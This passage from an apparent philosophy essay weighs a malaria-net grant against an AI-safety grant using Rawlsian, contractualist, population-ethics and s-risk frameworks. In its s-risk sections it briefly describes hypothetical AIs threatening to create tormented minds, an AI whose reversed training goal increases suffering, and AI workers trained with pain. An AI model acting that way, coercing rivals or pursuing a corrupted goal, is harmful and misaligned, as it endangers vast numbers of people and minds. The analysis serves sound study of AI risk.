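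A global difference principle of this kind would apply to persons rather than states. It would probably move a lot of money from rich countries to poor ones, but it could also require a poor country to reduce inequality among its own citizens if that would help the poorest people in the world. Beitz expected governments to carry out most of the redistribution because they are better placed to do so than individuals. He knew that nobody could enforce such a scheme, and noted that the United Nations hadn't even persuaded rich countries to give 0.75% of their output. But he argued that an obstacle counts against an ideal only if nobody can ever remove it.

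Pogge's proposal is more modest and more specific. Each people would keep control of its resources but pay a tax when it extracted them or discharged pollution. The tax would raise up to 1 percent of world output, about $270 billion a year in 1994, for the world's poorest people. A charge of $2 a barrel on crude oil would have raised about a sixth of that and added about 5 cents to a gallon of petrol. The money would go to governments that used it well or, if a government was corrupt, to other agencies. If neither could help a country's poor, the money would go where it could reduce poverty more. If a country refused to pay, the others would collect its share through duties on its trade.

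Pogge argued that even Rawls's representatives of peoples should accept this tax. If they care at all about their people's standard of living, they would accept it whether they reason by maximin or by averages, because extra income matters more to a poor people than to a rich one. If they care only about just institutions at home, they still have a reason to prefer it, because large inequalities let rich countries and their companies corrupt the politics of poor ones.

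That last argument also challenges Rawls's view that poverty has mostly domestic causes. Pogge's examples include foreign governments that install friendly rulers and firms that bribe officials to accept hazardous waste. In later work he added that international rules reward coups by letting anyone who seizes power in a country sell its resources and borrow in its name. Pogge (2004) therefore called it a serious error to ask only how much the rich should give away, since people who help to cause poverty have a duty to stop. Beitz was more cautious about the causes, writing in a 1999 afterword that the evidence on natural resources was unsettled, since resource-rich developing countries tend to grow more slowly than those without resources. But he thought it might be impossible to separate a country's domestic problems from its place in the world economy.

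Another difficulty with the global contract is that the rich may gain little from it. The philosopher Brian Barry pointed out that rich countries would almost certainly lose from a worldwide insurance scheme against economic misfortune. Martha Nussbaum, in a text from the Don Dunstan Foundation (2018), finds the global contract more promising than Rawls's two stages but thinks it can't justify redistribution to poorer nations without major departures from the contract approach. Beitz replied that rich citizens could make the same complaint about their poor compatriots, and that Rawls gives it no weight because his parties start from equality. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the difference principle at home, but, as Beitz acknowledged, it gives no reason to accept the principle in the first place.

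### Shared coercion as the boundary

Some philosophers argue that priority to the worst off stops at the border because of what a state does to its own citizens. Nagel (2005) argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* that everyone has humanitarian duties to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights, wherever the victims live, but that socioeconomic justice arises only among people who share a state. On his view, the state forces its laws on its citizens and also treats them as joint authors of those laws. When the laws produce arbitrary inequalities, the citizens who lose can demand a justification that foreigners can't, because they are made to support the system in their own name.

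Michael Blake argued for a similar conclusion in 2001, starting from the value of autonomy. Coercion threatens autonomy, so a state has to justify it to each person it coerces. Laws of property, contract and tax are coercive, and they largely determine who ends up with how much. The poorest citizens can therefore ask why the state enforces these laws when different laws would leave them better off. Foreigners don't live under that state's laws, so on Blake's view they have a claim against being too poor to live autonomously but no claim against merely having less than its citizens do.

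Freeman (2006), in *The law of peoples, social cooperation, human rights, and distributive justice*, adds a practical argument. The difference principle is a guide to designing property law and other economic institutions, so it needs a legislature that can apply it to a legal system. The world has neither, and Freeman thinks no feasible global state could supply them.

Beitz's afterword gives the main cosmopolitan reply, which is that global institutions also apply to people largely without their consent and can shape their whole lives. A poor country may have no practical way to stay outside the rules of trade and finance. Border controls are coercive too, since a guard who turns back a migrant uses force against someone who has no vote on the rule. Nagel can answer that these institutions don't claim to act in the name of the people they affect. That is true, but it's odd if people have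 a weaker complaint because no one claimed to represent them.

Others doubt that Nagel's argument works within the state. Mises Review credits him with making sense of Rawls's position, but objects that he hasn't shown why people should set up such a coercive enterprise at all. Mraz (2010) argues that such institutions aren't sufficient to create strong egalitarian duties. A government might justify its laws to a poor citizen by protecting basic rights and guaranteeing a decent minimum, without making the poorest as well off as possible. If that is enough within the state, shared coercion doesn't explain why the difference principle should apply only there.

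Nagel and Blake give a good reason to think that fellow citizens can owe one another something extra, but neither thinks a child's death from malaria matters less because it happens abroad.

### What each view means for the two grants

Rawls didn't discuss malaria nets in *The Law of Peoples*, so we can only infer what his duty of assistance implies about them. On a strict reading, it may not support the poverty grant. The duty is about institutions, while nets and medicine protect individuals. It also ends when a country has a decent government, even if malaria is still killing children there. And it binds peoples, acting through their governments, rather than private donors. Pogge noticed a related problem in Rawls's 1993 lecture, which seemed to require food aid only where poverty was the sole obstacle to just institutions. Countries that faced other obstacles too would have no claim of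 justice to food aid.

Rawls's duty of assistance can be read more generously, because he wrote that it covers meeting basic needs and securing human rights, and a country may find it easier to build good institutions when fewer of its people are ill. *How Demanding Is the Duty of Assistance?* notes that many of Rawls's critics accept that the duty would end much of global poverty if rich countries fulfilled it. Tasioulas, in *Global Justice without an end?*, keeps a cut-off but would extend assistance until a society respects the right to an adequate standard of living, and providing nets fits that version much better.

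Even on the strict reading, the donor has Rawls's natural duty to help people in danger. That duty applies across borders, but it doesn't favour the poverty grant over the AI grant.

A global difference principle makes the poorest people in the world the reference group. If that means everyone in extreme poverty, the poverty grant does better throughout the stipulated range of risk, as before. However, Beitz and Pogge were arguing about institutions, and a donor who agrees with them might prefer to spend the $10 million campaigning for something like Pogge's tax. One year of that tax, at the 1994 figure, is 27,000 times the size of the grant, so a campaign with a 1 in 27,000 chance of securing a single year of it would match the poverty grant in expected money for the poor. The campaign would save fewer lives in expectation, because cheap ways of saving them would run out long before anyone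 had spent $270 billion. Many people are uneasy about the AI grant because it would almost certainly achieve nothing, and the same is true of the campaign.

For Nagel and Blake, both the poverty grant and protecting 8 billion people from being killed fall under humanitarian duty. Neither philosopher's argument gives the poorest foreigners Rawlsian priority over everyone else. If we also assume that each death counts equally under this duty, the break-even risk returns to 2.5 percent.

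Pogge's argument about harm could strengthen the case for the poverty grant, because the duty to stop or repair a harm is usually stricter than the duty to help. It could strengthen the case for the AI grant in the same way if the donor's own country is building the dangerous systems.

### When one country's developers endanger everyone

Suppose companies in a single country of 340 million people are creating the stipulated 10 percent risk. Of the 800 million expected deaths, 34 million would be in that country and 766 million elsewhere, so about 96 percent would be among people with no vote there.

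Rawls didn't address this case, but several things he wrote bear on it. His parties want to protect their people's security and independence. They reject utilitarianism because no people would agree, as a first principle, that benefits to another people outweigh hardships imposed on itself. They set up cooperative organizations, to which larger peoples contribute more, and they correct any unjustified distributive effects. They don't want a world government, which Rawls, following Kant, expected to become either a despotism or a fragile empire full of civil strife.

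The rest is inference. A representative who doesn't know whether their people is building the AI or only living with the danger would be unlikely to accept a rule that lets each country take whatever risks its own citizens tolerate. They would more plausibly agree to disclose dangerous projects, allow outside inspection and let a common body set limits. Such an agreement also avoids the donor's problem that one $10 million grant leaves nearly all the risk in place. If all peoples kept to a strict agreement, they could in principle remove the danger from this source, so maximin could be used to choose between the options.

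The representatives would set stricter or looser limits depending on what they care about. Rawls thought no society can justifiably ask for more wealth than it needs to sustain just institutions. If so, most of the prosperity AI might bring counts for little in the second original position, and the representatives would be very cautious. Pogge's delegates, who also care about living standards, would worry that they might represent a poor country for which AI means better medicine and harvests, so they would accept more risk or insist that the country developing AI share the gains.

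Rawls's text gives less support for using force. He allowed war in self-defence against the expansionist policies of aggressive states, and a careless AI project isn't a policy of expansion. He also wrote that independence doesn't protect a government from intervention in grave cases, but he was discussing violations of human rights. Someone could argue that exposing 8 billion people to a 10 percent chance of death is such a violation. That would extend Rawls's view a long way, and the principle would be dangerous when nobody can measure the risk.

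The representatives would probably also agree that the country creating the danger should pay to reduce it, much as Pogge's tax charges countries for the pollution they discharge. A donor elsewhere could then say that the AI grant is that country's responsibility and make the poverty grant instead. This division is fair if the country pays. If it doesn't, the AI grant would still avert 8,000 expected deaths at the stipulated 10 percent risk, and most of the people saved would have had no part in creating the danger.

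## Deciding whether future and possible people count

People who haven't been born yet have even less say over AI than foreigners do. Many of them will exist only if we make certain choices. This is a problem for Rawls's method, which asks what people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, because what they agree to affects who will exist.

### Saving for later generations

Rawls approached future people mainly through the question of saving. Each generation inherits land, machines, knowledge and institutions, and must decide how much to consume and how much to pass on. Utilitarianism can require a generation to save a great deal, because so many people may live in the future. Mogensen's *The good news about just saving* cites a model by Arrow in which the best plan requires the present generation to save at least two thirds of what it produces. Arrow thought this an unacceptable strain.

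If each generation is richer than the one before, the first is the worst off, and saving for its successors only makes it poorer. The difference principle gives priority to the worst off, so it would forbid the first generation to save, and everyone after it would stay poor too. Rawls therefore didn't apply the principle between generations. He instead proposed a just savings principle, under which each generation saves until society can support just institutions and after that only has to preserve them.

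Rawls found it harder to explain why anyone behind the veil would agree to save for later generations. His parties all belong to the same generation, though they don't know which one. If they are self-interested, they seem to have no reason to save, because nothing they do can change whether their ancestors saved. In 1971 Rawls assumed that the parties cared about their descendants, as heads of families do. The philosopher Jane English objected that this left open how much they cared, and that some people have no children.

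English's own solution (1977) was for the parties to assume that other generations also follow just principles. If they choose a principle that requires saving, they can expect their ancestors to have saved for them. Rawls later adopted a version of this, in which the parties must choose a principle "they would want preceding generations to have followed".

### A first generation with no reason to save

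English's amendment works only if the parties don't know which generation they belong to. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, argue that the options themselves may tell them. In their Case One, the first generation can either consume everything and leave no descendants, or save and have children who will be much richer. Some illustrative numbers for each generation's standard of living make the problem easier to see:

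| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Consume everything, have no children | 5 | Never exists |
| Save and have children | 1 | 13 |

The parties can then reason as follows:

1. The second generation will exist only if we choose to save.
2. Nobody can take part in a choice that might make it true that they never existed.
3. We must therefore all belong to the first generation.
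4. We will have 5 if we consume everything and only 1 if we save.
5. So we should consume everything and leave no descendants.

English's amendment doesn't stop them. The first generation has no predecessors, so it can't want them to have done anything different.

A Rawlsian might want to exclude the selfish option, since it lets the parties work out who they are. Gustafsson and Mogensen answer that the veil is meant to hide facts that distinguish some people from others. If the parties choose to have no descendants, the first generation will be the only people who ever live. "I belong to the first generation" will then be true of everyone, so it won't distinguish anyone.

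Another idea is to put possible people behind the veil as well. This gives a say to people who may never live under the principles. It also requires them to compare being alive with never existing, and many philosophers doubt that the comparison makes sense.

A similar puzzle arises for any later generation that could make itself richer by risking humanity's survival, because the people who would never be born if humanity died out can't object from behind the veil of ignorance.

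### Treating the choice as evidence

Gustafsson and Mogensen's remedy comes from a dispute in decision theory. Causal decision theory recommends the act we can expect to cause the best result. Evidential decision theory recommends the act we would be happiest to learn we were going to choose.

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take a second box, which visibly contains $1,000. Taking both boxes gets you an extra $1,000 whatever the predictor did, so causal decision theory recommends it. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do that almost always find $1 million in it.

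English's suggestion makes sense if the parties see their choice of principles only as evidence about what their society is like. They can't cause their ancestors to have saved, but they assume that every generation follows the just principle, so choosing to save is evidence that their ancestors saved for them.

It also blocks the reasoning in Case One, which relied on the parties' choice causally affecting whether the second generation exists. The parties no longer think it does. If they choose saving, they learn that there are probably two generations and that they might belong to the richer one. With the illustrative numbers and an equal chance of being in either generation, they can expect (1 + 13)/2 = 7, which is more than 5.

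Mogensen argues that Rawlsians have tacitly relied on evidential decision theory, a disputed theory, all along. They ignore the possibility that the parties will disagree, because identical people in identical positions will choose alike. Evidential theory makes this easy to justify, since my choice is evidence of yours. Under causal decision theory, I would need an independent estimate of what you will do, and I would have to consider what happens if we fail to agree. Rawlsians' existing reliance on evidential theory makes it less arbitrary to use it to rescue Rawls, though anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem still has a reason to reject this remedy.

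### From the evidential veil to average utilitarianism

What would the parties choose once they see things this way? Rawls didn't recommend maximin for saving, so Gustafsson and Mogensen assume that the parties maximize expected utility. It then matters how they estimate their chances of belonging to a generation that may never exist. Suppose the first generation has 5 if it doesn't save and 1 if it does, and that after it saves, the toss of a coin decides whether a second generation will exist and have 13. There are at least three ways to value saving:

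- **Average over the generations, supposing that each exists.** The first has 1 and the second has 13, so saving is worth 7.
- **Treat every possible position as equally likely.** The parties might be the first generation with successors, the first generation without successors, or the second generation. Saving is worth (1 + 1 + 13)/3 = 5.
- **Take the average in each outcome and then weight it by its probability.** The average is 7 if the second generation exists and 1 if it doesn't, so saving is worth 4.

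Not saving is worth 5, so saving can come out better, equal or worse. Gustafsson and Mogensen choose between the methods by testing them on series of decisions. In one test, averaging over the generations leads the parties to choose a plan that gives the first generation 2 or 10, depending on chance, even though another plan would have given it 3 or 11 without affecting anyone else. Treating every position as equally likely fails a similar test. Only the last method passes, so they conclude that the parties would maximize the expected average well-being of everyone who ever lives.

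But on that method, saving in the coin-toss case is worth 4 and not saving is worth 5, so the first generation again consumes everything and leaves no descendants. With the evidential remedy, the parties don't always choose to be the last generation, but they still do when the gamble on survival is worth too little.

Under average utilitarianism, the better grant in the worked case depends on how good future lives will be. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average well-being of 10, and survival would add 10¹⁴ more people, which is Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. At the assumed risk of 10 percent, the AI grant raises the chance of survival by one in a million. If future people would average 11, this raises the expected average by about a millionth of a point, about fifty times as much as the poverty grant, which would give 2,000 people an extra 10 points each.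 If future people would average 9, the AI grant lowers the expected average by the same amount, so the poverty grant is better.

Many philosophers think average utilitarianism is wrong because it implies, for example, that whether we should have children depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that self-interested parties wouldn't care about such objections, but admit that the objections may count against the whole contractualist method.

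### Would the parties worry about extinction?

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, think that people in the original position would be "greatly concerned" to reduce existential risk. They start from English's amendment and argue that no generation would want its predecessors to have followed principles that threatened its existence. They also point out that Rawls put meeting basic needs before even the equal liberties, at least so far as people need this to use their liberties, and people must be alive to use them.

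Case One undermines the appeal to earlier generations, because if the parties can work out that they are the first generation, they have no predecessors to worry about. Porter and Gibbons consider a related objection, that extinction threatens only people who will never exist. They answer that duties to the future come from the nature of justice, which requires fair cooperation across time, and not from the claims of particular future people. That may be true, but it assumes what the original position was supposed to establish.

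The evidential view helps only in part. The parties are certain that they exist, so learning that their ancestors risked extinction can't make them fear that they were never born. It might even be good news, because if the gamble paid off, they inherited the benefits. But they can still fear belonging to the generation that dies when such a gamble fails.

Porter and Gibbons avoid this difficulty with another argument. They cite Ord's estimate that the total existential risk over the next century is about 1 in 6, and argue that no generation facing anything close to that would want principles that got in the way of its own survival. The argument still holds in Case One, since even people who plan to consume everything want to live long enough to do it. It gives the parties a reason to prevent an AI catastrophe that might kill them, but no reason to prevent a quiet end to humanity after their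 deaths. The 8,000 expected deaths that the AI grant would avert among people alive now, at the stipulated risk of 10 percent, therefore count in its favor again. But malaria also threatens people's basic needs, so the parties' concern about extinction doesn't show that the AI grant should come first.

Porter and Gibbons then use their premise against Rawls's requirement that a just society be a democracy. They argue that most voters know little about politics, have little incentive to think carefully about it, and reward politicians for quick results, whereas most existential risks are complicated, unlikely in any given year and far off. They conclude that, because nobody knows which political system would handle these risks best, the parties have a reason to drop the requirement and let societies experiment, for example with choosing legislators by lot or giving more influence to people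 who know more. All of Rawls's other liberties would stay. Porter and Gibbons don't claim that democracy handles these risks worse than the alternatives, or that their reason outweighs everything in democracy's favour.

Even this limited conclusion is doubtful. Porter and Gibbons accept that nobody can find out by trial which system prevents extinction, so the experiments could only show how well each one handles lesser long-term problems. An experiment in taking away people's votes might be hard to reverse, because those people could not vote to get them back. Porter and Gibbons define existential catastrophe to include permanent oppression, so the experiments could increase the risk they are meant to reduce.

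### Maximin when the number of people varies

The comparisons so far have involved options in which the same people exist. A natural way to extend maximin is to compare the worst life that anyone ever lives under each option. Adding people can never make the worst life better, but it can add a worse one.

Suppose the worst life so far had a lifetime well-being of −50, where anything below zero is a life not worth living. If humanity survives, billions of people will have 80 and one will have −51. Maximin then ranks a painless end to humanity today above survival, however well off the billions would be. This holds even if everyone alive today wants to go on living, because dying painlessly wouldn't leave any of them as badly off as −50.

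A longer future makes such a life more likely. Suppose again that 100 billion people have lived so far and 10¹⁴ are still to come. If future lives varied in the same way as past ones, there would be about a 99.9 percent chance that the worst life of all lies in the future. To change this, life would have to become much safer for the worst-off people, not just better on average.

This version of maximin also gives no weight to helping the poor, because the worst life in history is probably over and neither grant can improve it. The only difference between the grants that matters under this rule is that the AI grant makes a longer future, and therefore an even worse life, slightly more likely.

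Economists have tried to repair the rule. Zuber (2018), in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, begins with a simple version that compares only the worst-off person in each population. It ranks one person with a well-being of 10 above a billion people if the worst off among them has 9. Zuber's own rule gives weight to numbers. If the worst-off person has a well-being of *e* and there are *n* people, the population's score is

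*κₙ* × *e* if *e* is above zero, and just *e* if it is zero or below.

The weight *κₙ* is 1 for a single person and never falls as the population grows. If it were 2 for a billion people, they would score 18 in the example and beat the single person's 10. If the weight also has an upper limit, the rule avoids what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that some huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. With a limit of 2, for instance, a population whose worst-off member has 4 can score at most 8, so it can't beat one whose worst-off member has 10.

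But the weight doesn't apply when the worst life is below zero, and history surely contains such lives already. In the earlier example, ending humanity scores −50 and survival scores −51, however many happy people survival adds. Zuber's rule improves the comparison of populations in which every life is worth living, but it doesn't change this argument for extinction. Other economists count a new life as an improvement only if it is above some critical level, which raises separate problems about where to set that level.

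Zuber also models a present generation that shares a natural resource with a possible future one. If maximin gives no weight to the number of people, it always recommends having no second generation, because each extra person leaves less for everyone else. Average utilitarianism can recommend having one if the resource and technology grow fast enough to make that generation rich.

A Rawlsian can answer that none of this is about the difference principle, which judges how institutions distribute advantages, not whether people should exist. If it applied to every act that might lead to someone being badly off, it would forbid almost everything, including having children. This is a fair defence of Rawls, who in any case didn't apply the principle between generations. It is less help to a donor who already applies the principle outside institutions. That donor has to restrict it, for example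 by counting among the worst off only people who will exist whatever the donor does. This restriction avoids the argument for extinction, but it also excludes nearly all the people whom longtermists want to protect.

### The contractualist case for malaria nets

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also deals with what people could accept, but it uses no veil of ignorance. On his view, an act is wrong if we can't justify it to each person it affects. In his best-known example, a technician, Jones, is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and you can rescue him only by interrupting the World Cup final for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks you must rescue him, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer's complaint comes close to his.

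Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* applies contractualism to charity (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets). In the paper, a person's claim is stronger the more an act improves that person's prospects. Suppose Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people have a 1 percent chance each, and you can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would avert two expected deaths and helping Amy only half of one, but contractualism probably favours Amy because her claim is fifty times as strong as anyone else's.

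Possible people have very weak claims under this test. A man may produce 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so one couple could in principle have about 700 quadrillion different children. The chance that any particular child will exist is almost zero, and Rethink Priorities discounts that child's claim accordingly. Under contractualism we can't add such claims together, so even 10¹⁴ future people can't outweigh a child who needs a bed net today.

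People alive now have stronger claims to protection from AI. Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI risk would take priority if the risk, and the work's effect on it, were large enough, but doubts that most people should think they are. On the stipulated figures, if the risk is 10 percent, the AI grant improves each person's chance of survival by 1 in a million. Suppose the poverty grant saves 2,000 lives by giving nets to 2 million people. Each recipient then gains a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved, and so has a claim a thousand times as strong. To match it, the AI grant would have to remove a hundredth of the risk rather than a hundred-thousandth.

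In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) argues that each person's claim to a reduction in risk can be very weak even if we assume that future people have the same kind of claims as anyone else, without a discount for unlikely existence. For example, a philanthropist can save ten patients who will otherwise certainly die, or fund AI security research that lowers the risk of death for 100 million people from 1 in a million to 5 in 10 million. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but each person's claim to it is minute. Curran reaches a similar conclusion if we consider whoever would actually die instead of particular, identified people. There would be many complaints, but we have to discount each one because the research only slightly changes the chance that it arises.

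This result depends on judging one grant at a time. If 100,000 donors each faced the worked case and reasoned this way, they would all choose nets and leave a 10 percent risk of extinction in place. At the stipulated prices, they could together have removed that risk, raising every living person's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. A contractualist might still favour the 200 million people whom the same trillion dollars could save from malaria, but could no longer dismiss people's claims to protection from extinction as tiny.

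### What contractualists can find wrong with extinction

In 2017, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four reasons why human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, bring pain or death to people already alive, and cause them psychological distress. She argued that contractualists can accept only the last two. On this view, an AI catastrophe would be a terrible wrong to the 8 billion people it killed, but the loss of later generations would not add to the wrong.

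Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in this kind of contractualism prevents us from giving weight to the interests of people who may never exist, so anyone who wants to exclude those people needs a further argument. Even if they are right, this wouldn't help the AI grant much in Rethink Priorities' calculation, where possible people do have claims but those claims turn out to be extremely weak.

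Scanlon's view is easy to confuse with Rawls's because both are based on what people could reasonably accept. Rawls's parties choose institutions without knowing who they are, and his difference principle favours the people who have least. Scanlon's contractualism can apply to a single act, and it favours whoever has the most at stake. If you could either save a rich woman from drowning or give a poor man $50, Scanlon would have you save the woman, although the man is worse off. Both views favour malaria nets only because the people who most need them are usually poor as well as in danger.

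### Neglecting the present one grant at a time

In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, Hupfer raises an objection that doesn't depend on contractualism. If we count future people equally and try to do the most good with each dollar, we will almost always spend it on the far future. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimates, even spending on asteroids, at about 300,000 lives per $100, does far more good than spending on bednets. One such decision does little damage, but Hupfer argues that a long series of them would systematically neglect the people who need help most today, especially in poor countries.

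Longtermists often reply that their projects don't seriously harm anyone in the short term. Hupfer compares these projects to a law that doesn't mention a minority but gradually diverts resources from it to a better-off group. After ten years the minority is much worse off, and we could reasonably say the law has seriously harmed it. If longtermists hold that such harm is always wrong, they have to give up longtermism. If they hold that high enough stakes can justify it, a prohibition on serious harm will never protect anyone, because the stakes are always high enough when trillions of future lives are counted.

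Hupfer thinks this leaves longtermists with two options. They can accept that their theory may require neglecting people today, or they can look for a new principle that sometimes puts those people first. Hupfer examines several such principles and argues that each either fails or departs from longtermism. A donor could reserve half of every budget for the present, but would have to explain why half, when longtermism implies that each of those dollars would do vastly more good elsewhere.

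In the worked case, donors who kept making the AI grant until they had eliminated the stipulated risk would neglect 200 million people whom the same money could have saved. In practice, they would probably run out of useful safety research long before that, after which the money would do more good if spent on nets. Hupfer's objection is also weaker against a donor who makes the AI grant to protect people alive today, since that donor would switch to nets once the expected deaths averted per grant fell below 2,000. At the stipulated risk of 10 percent, a donor who counts 10¹⁴ future lives would continue until a grant did about 1/50,000 as much good as the first.

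## Deciding whether extinction or extreme suffering is the worst outcome

So far, the worst outcome in the worked case has been that everyone dies. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that something could be worse. They start from the idea of a fate worse than death. In one survey they cite, most of the severely ill hospital patients rated being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than dying. Those patients were mostly imagining the conditions rather than living with them, but some people who do live with such conditions choose euthanasia where the law allows it. Similarly, a civilization might survive in a state worse than extinction.

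An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which Sotala and Gloor describe as "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". This definition covers some futures that many people would welcome. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, and 99 percent of them do well while 1 percent are miserable, then a trillion people will be miserable, about ten times the number who have ever lived. Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, a 2017 talk, treats s-risks as a kind of existential risk but admits an exception, since someone might think that a universe with one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness was humanity reaching its full potential.

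People who disagree about the odds of an s-risk are therefore often talking about different things. The 2017 talk described s-risks as not much less likely than extinction from AI. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours guesses in *‘S-risks’* that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. Nobody has good evidence for either estimate, and 80,000 Hours thinks fewer than 50 people work explicitly on the problem.

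### By-product, design and conflict

Most of the proposed routes to an s-risk don't require anyone to want suffering. An AI running a huge industrial project might create billions of worker programs and train them with something like pain, because pain teaches quickly. Factory farming already causes suffering as a by-product, since farmers kill about 70 billion land animals a year to produce cheap meat, not to cause misery. The AI scenario depends on whether software can suffer, which philosophers dispute. Sotala and Gloor add that if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, programs that suffer by accident should be rarer.

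Suffering by design could come from a sadistic ruler with powerful technology, or from a mistake in training. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* describes a harmless example of such a mistake. OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated badly, but a bug made the model produce as many of them as it could. The same bug would be extremely dangerous in a much more powerful AI trained to reduce suffering, because the AI would try to increase suffering instead. An AI trained only to make paperclips would have no reason to aim at suffering.

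Powerful agents in conflict could also create suffering that none of them wants. Suppose two AIs compete for resources, and one shares human values. The other threatens to create billions of tormented minds unless its rival gives way, and carries out the threat when the rival refuses. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research is mainly about reducing conflict between powerful AI systems, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

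*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) also lists natural suffering as a kind of s-risk, such as wild animals starving on many planets. Baumann finds this less worrying than the other kinds because we have seen no sign of life elsewhere.

### Why maximin moves past extinction

Maximin can rank a painless end to humanity above survival, because a long future may contain a life worse than any so far, while an empty world contains nobody who is badly off. S-risks strengthen this argument, because future technology may be able to cause pain that current technology can't.

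Negative utilitarianism, which tries to minimize total suffering, faces a similar objection. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that it would justify using a weapon that killed everyone painlessly. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out a gap in this objection, which is that the weapon kills only humans and animals suffer too. Negative utilitarianism clearly favours the extinction of everything that can suffer, but it doesn't clearly favour the extinction of humanity alone. The argument from maximin has the same gap if animals count, because animals would still die painfully on an Earth without people.

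Maximin and negative utilitarianism measure "worst" differently. Suppose one person in one world has a lifetime well-being of −100, while a trillion people in a second world have −10 each. The second world is worse under negative utilitarianism because its total is far lower, at minus ten trillion, but the first is worse under maximin because it contains the worst single life.

If outcomes are judged by total suffering, the future matters far more than the present, because a civilization spread across many planets could produce much more suffering than exists on Earth today. If they are judged by the worst single life, the number of victims makes no difference. Someone being tortured to death in prison today, or slowly starving, may already be close to the lowest point a human life can reach. By this measure, a future with a trillion such lives would be no worse than the present world, and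 people suffering now have as strong a claim on a donor as anyone who might suffer later.

Sotala and Gloor reply that new technology may create states of mind worse than human biology allows. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, raises the same possibility. The 2017 talk illustrates it with a television story in which a man breaks the will of a digital copy of a woman by speeding up her time, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. A mind like hers could suffer for longer than any human has lived, which matters if we judge whole lives. But if we judge the worst moment, it isn't clear that anything could be much worse than the worst pain a human brain can already produce.

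Even if present victims are near the bottom, the poverty grant wouldn't necessarily save them. A child who dies of malaria after a few days of fever has lost nearly a whole life, but has probably suffered less than a prisoner tortured for years. A donor who wanted to help the person with the worst life would try to help the prisoner rather than the child.

### Extreme suffering in the worked case

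Suppose that extreme suffering on an astronomical scale is possible in the worked case, whichever grant the donor makes. Strict maximin still gives the donor no reason to make it less likely. Even if a third $10 million grant could cut the chance of such a future from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the worst possible outcome would be exactly as bad as before.

The worst life, somewhere in that terrible future, is the same under both of the original grants, so maximin ranks them equally on this measure. Leximin would favour the poverty grant, but only after comparing every miserable life to come before the 2,000 malaria deaths. On the total measure the result is stranger, because the rule counts a child's survival as a loss unless a death from malaria, with the illness and the parents' grief, involves more suffering than the decades of hardship that the saved child might live through.

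Among the rules built around the worst case, only the variant that makes the worst result as unlikely as possible would fund the third grant. But once the worst result is extreme suffering rather than extinction, this variant may no longer favour the AI grant. At the stipulated risk of 10 percent, that grant raises humanity's chance of surviving by one in a million. Let *q* be the chance that a surviving humanity ends up in a future of extreme suffering, and let *m* be the chance that an AI that had killed everyone would go on to create one itself. The AI grant then changes the chance of extreme suffering by

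(*q* − *m*)/1,000,000.

If *q* is 0.1 percent and *m* is 1 percent, the chance falls by 9 in a billion. If *m* is zero, because the AI leaves nothing behind that can suffer, the chance rises by 1 in a billion, and a donor following the variant would make the poverty grant instead, assuming it affects neither danger. The estimate of AI risk changes the size of the effect but not its direction. The direction depends on whether a hostile AI is more likely than our own descendants to fill the universe with suffering, and I doubt that anyone knows which is more likely.

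### AI work that lowers both risks

Some AI safety work reduces the risk of both extinction and extreme suffering, while other work reduces only one of these risks and might increase the other.

| Work | Chance of extinction | Chance of extreme suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing arms races and major wars | Falls | Falls |
| Designing AIs that settle disputes without threats | Probably falls | Falls |
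| Giving AI human values | Falls | Could fall or rise |
| Making an AI shut down after 1,000 years | Hardly changes | Falls, for suffering that would last longer |
| Building shelters against disasters | Falls | Hardly changes, or rises if more futures reach space |

The shutdown is a toy example from the 2017 talk, but it shows that preventing extinction and preventing extreme suffering can require different choices. The row about human values matters most, because much AI safety work is of this kind. Success would stop an indifferent AI from creating workers that suffer, but it could also give a cruel ruler a powerful tool. Partial success makes it more likely that an error will reverse the AI's goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide concludes that such work is unlikely to reliably reduce s-risks, and that research on cooperation between AI systems is more promising.

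A donor who cares about both extinction and extreme suffering could therefore ask what work an AI grant would fund. The worked case doesn't specify this, and the detail wasn't needed when only deaths were being considered.

### Gloor and Knutsson on preventing extinction

Lukas Gloor calls a moral view "downside-focused" if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. To illustrate, Gloor imagines that 10 percent of possible futures go on much like today and another 10 percent contain suffering on a cosmic scale. Turning every future of the first kind into a paradise would prevent less suffering than reducing the share of the second kind from 10 percent to 9.

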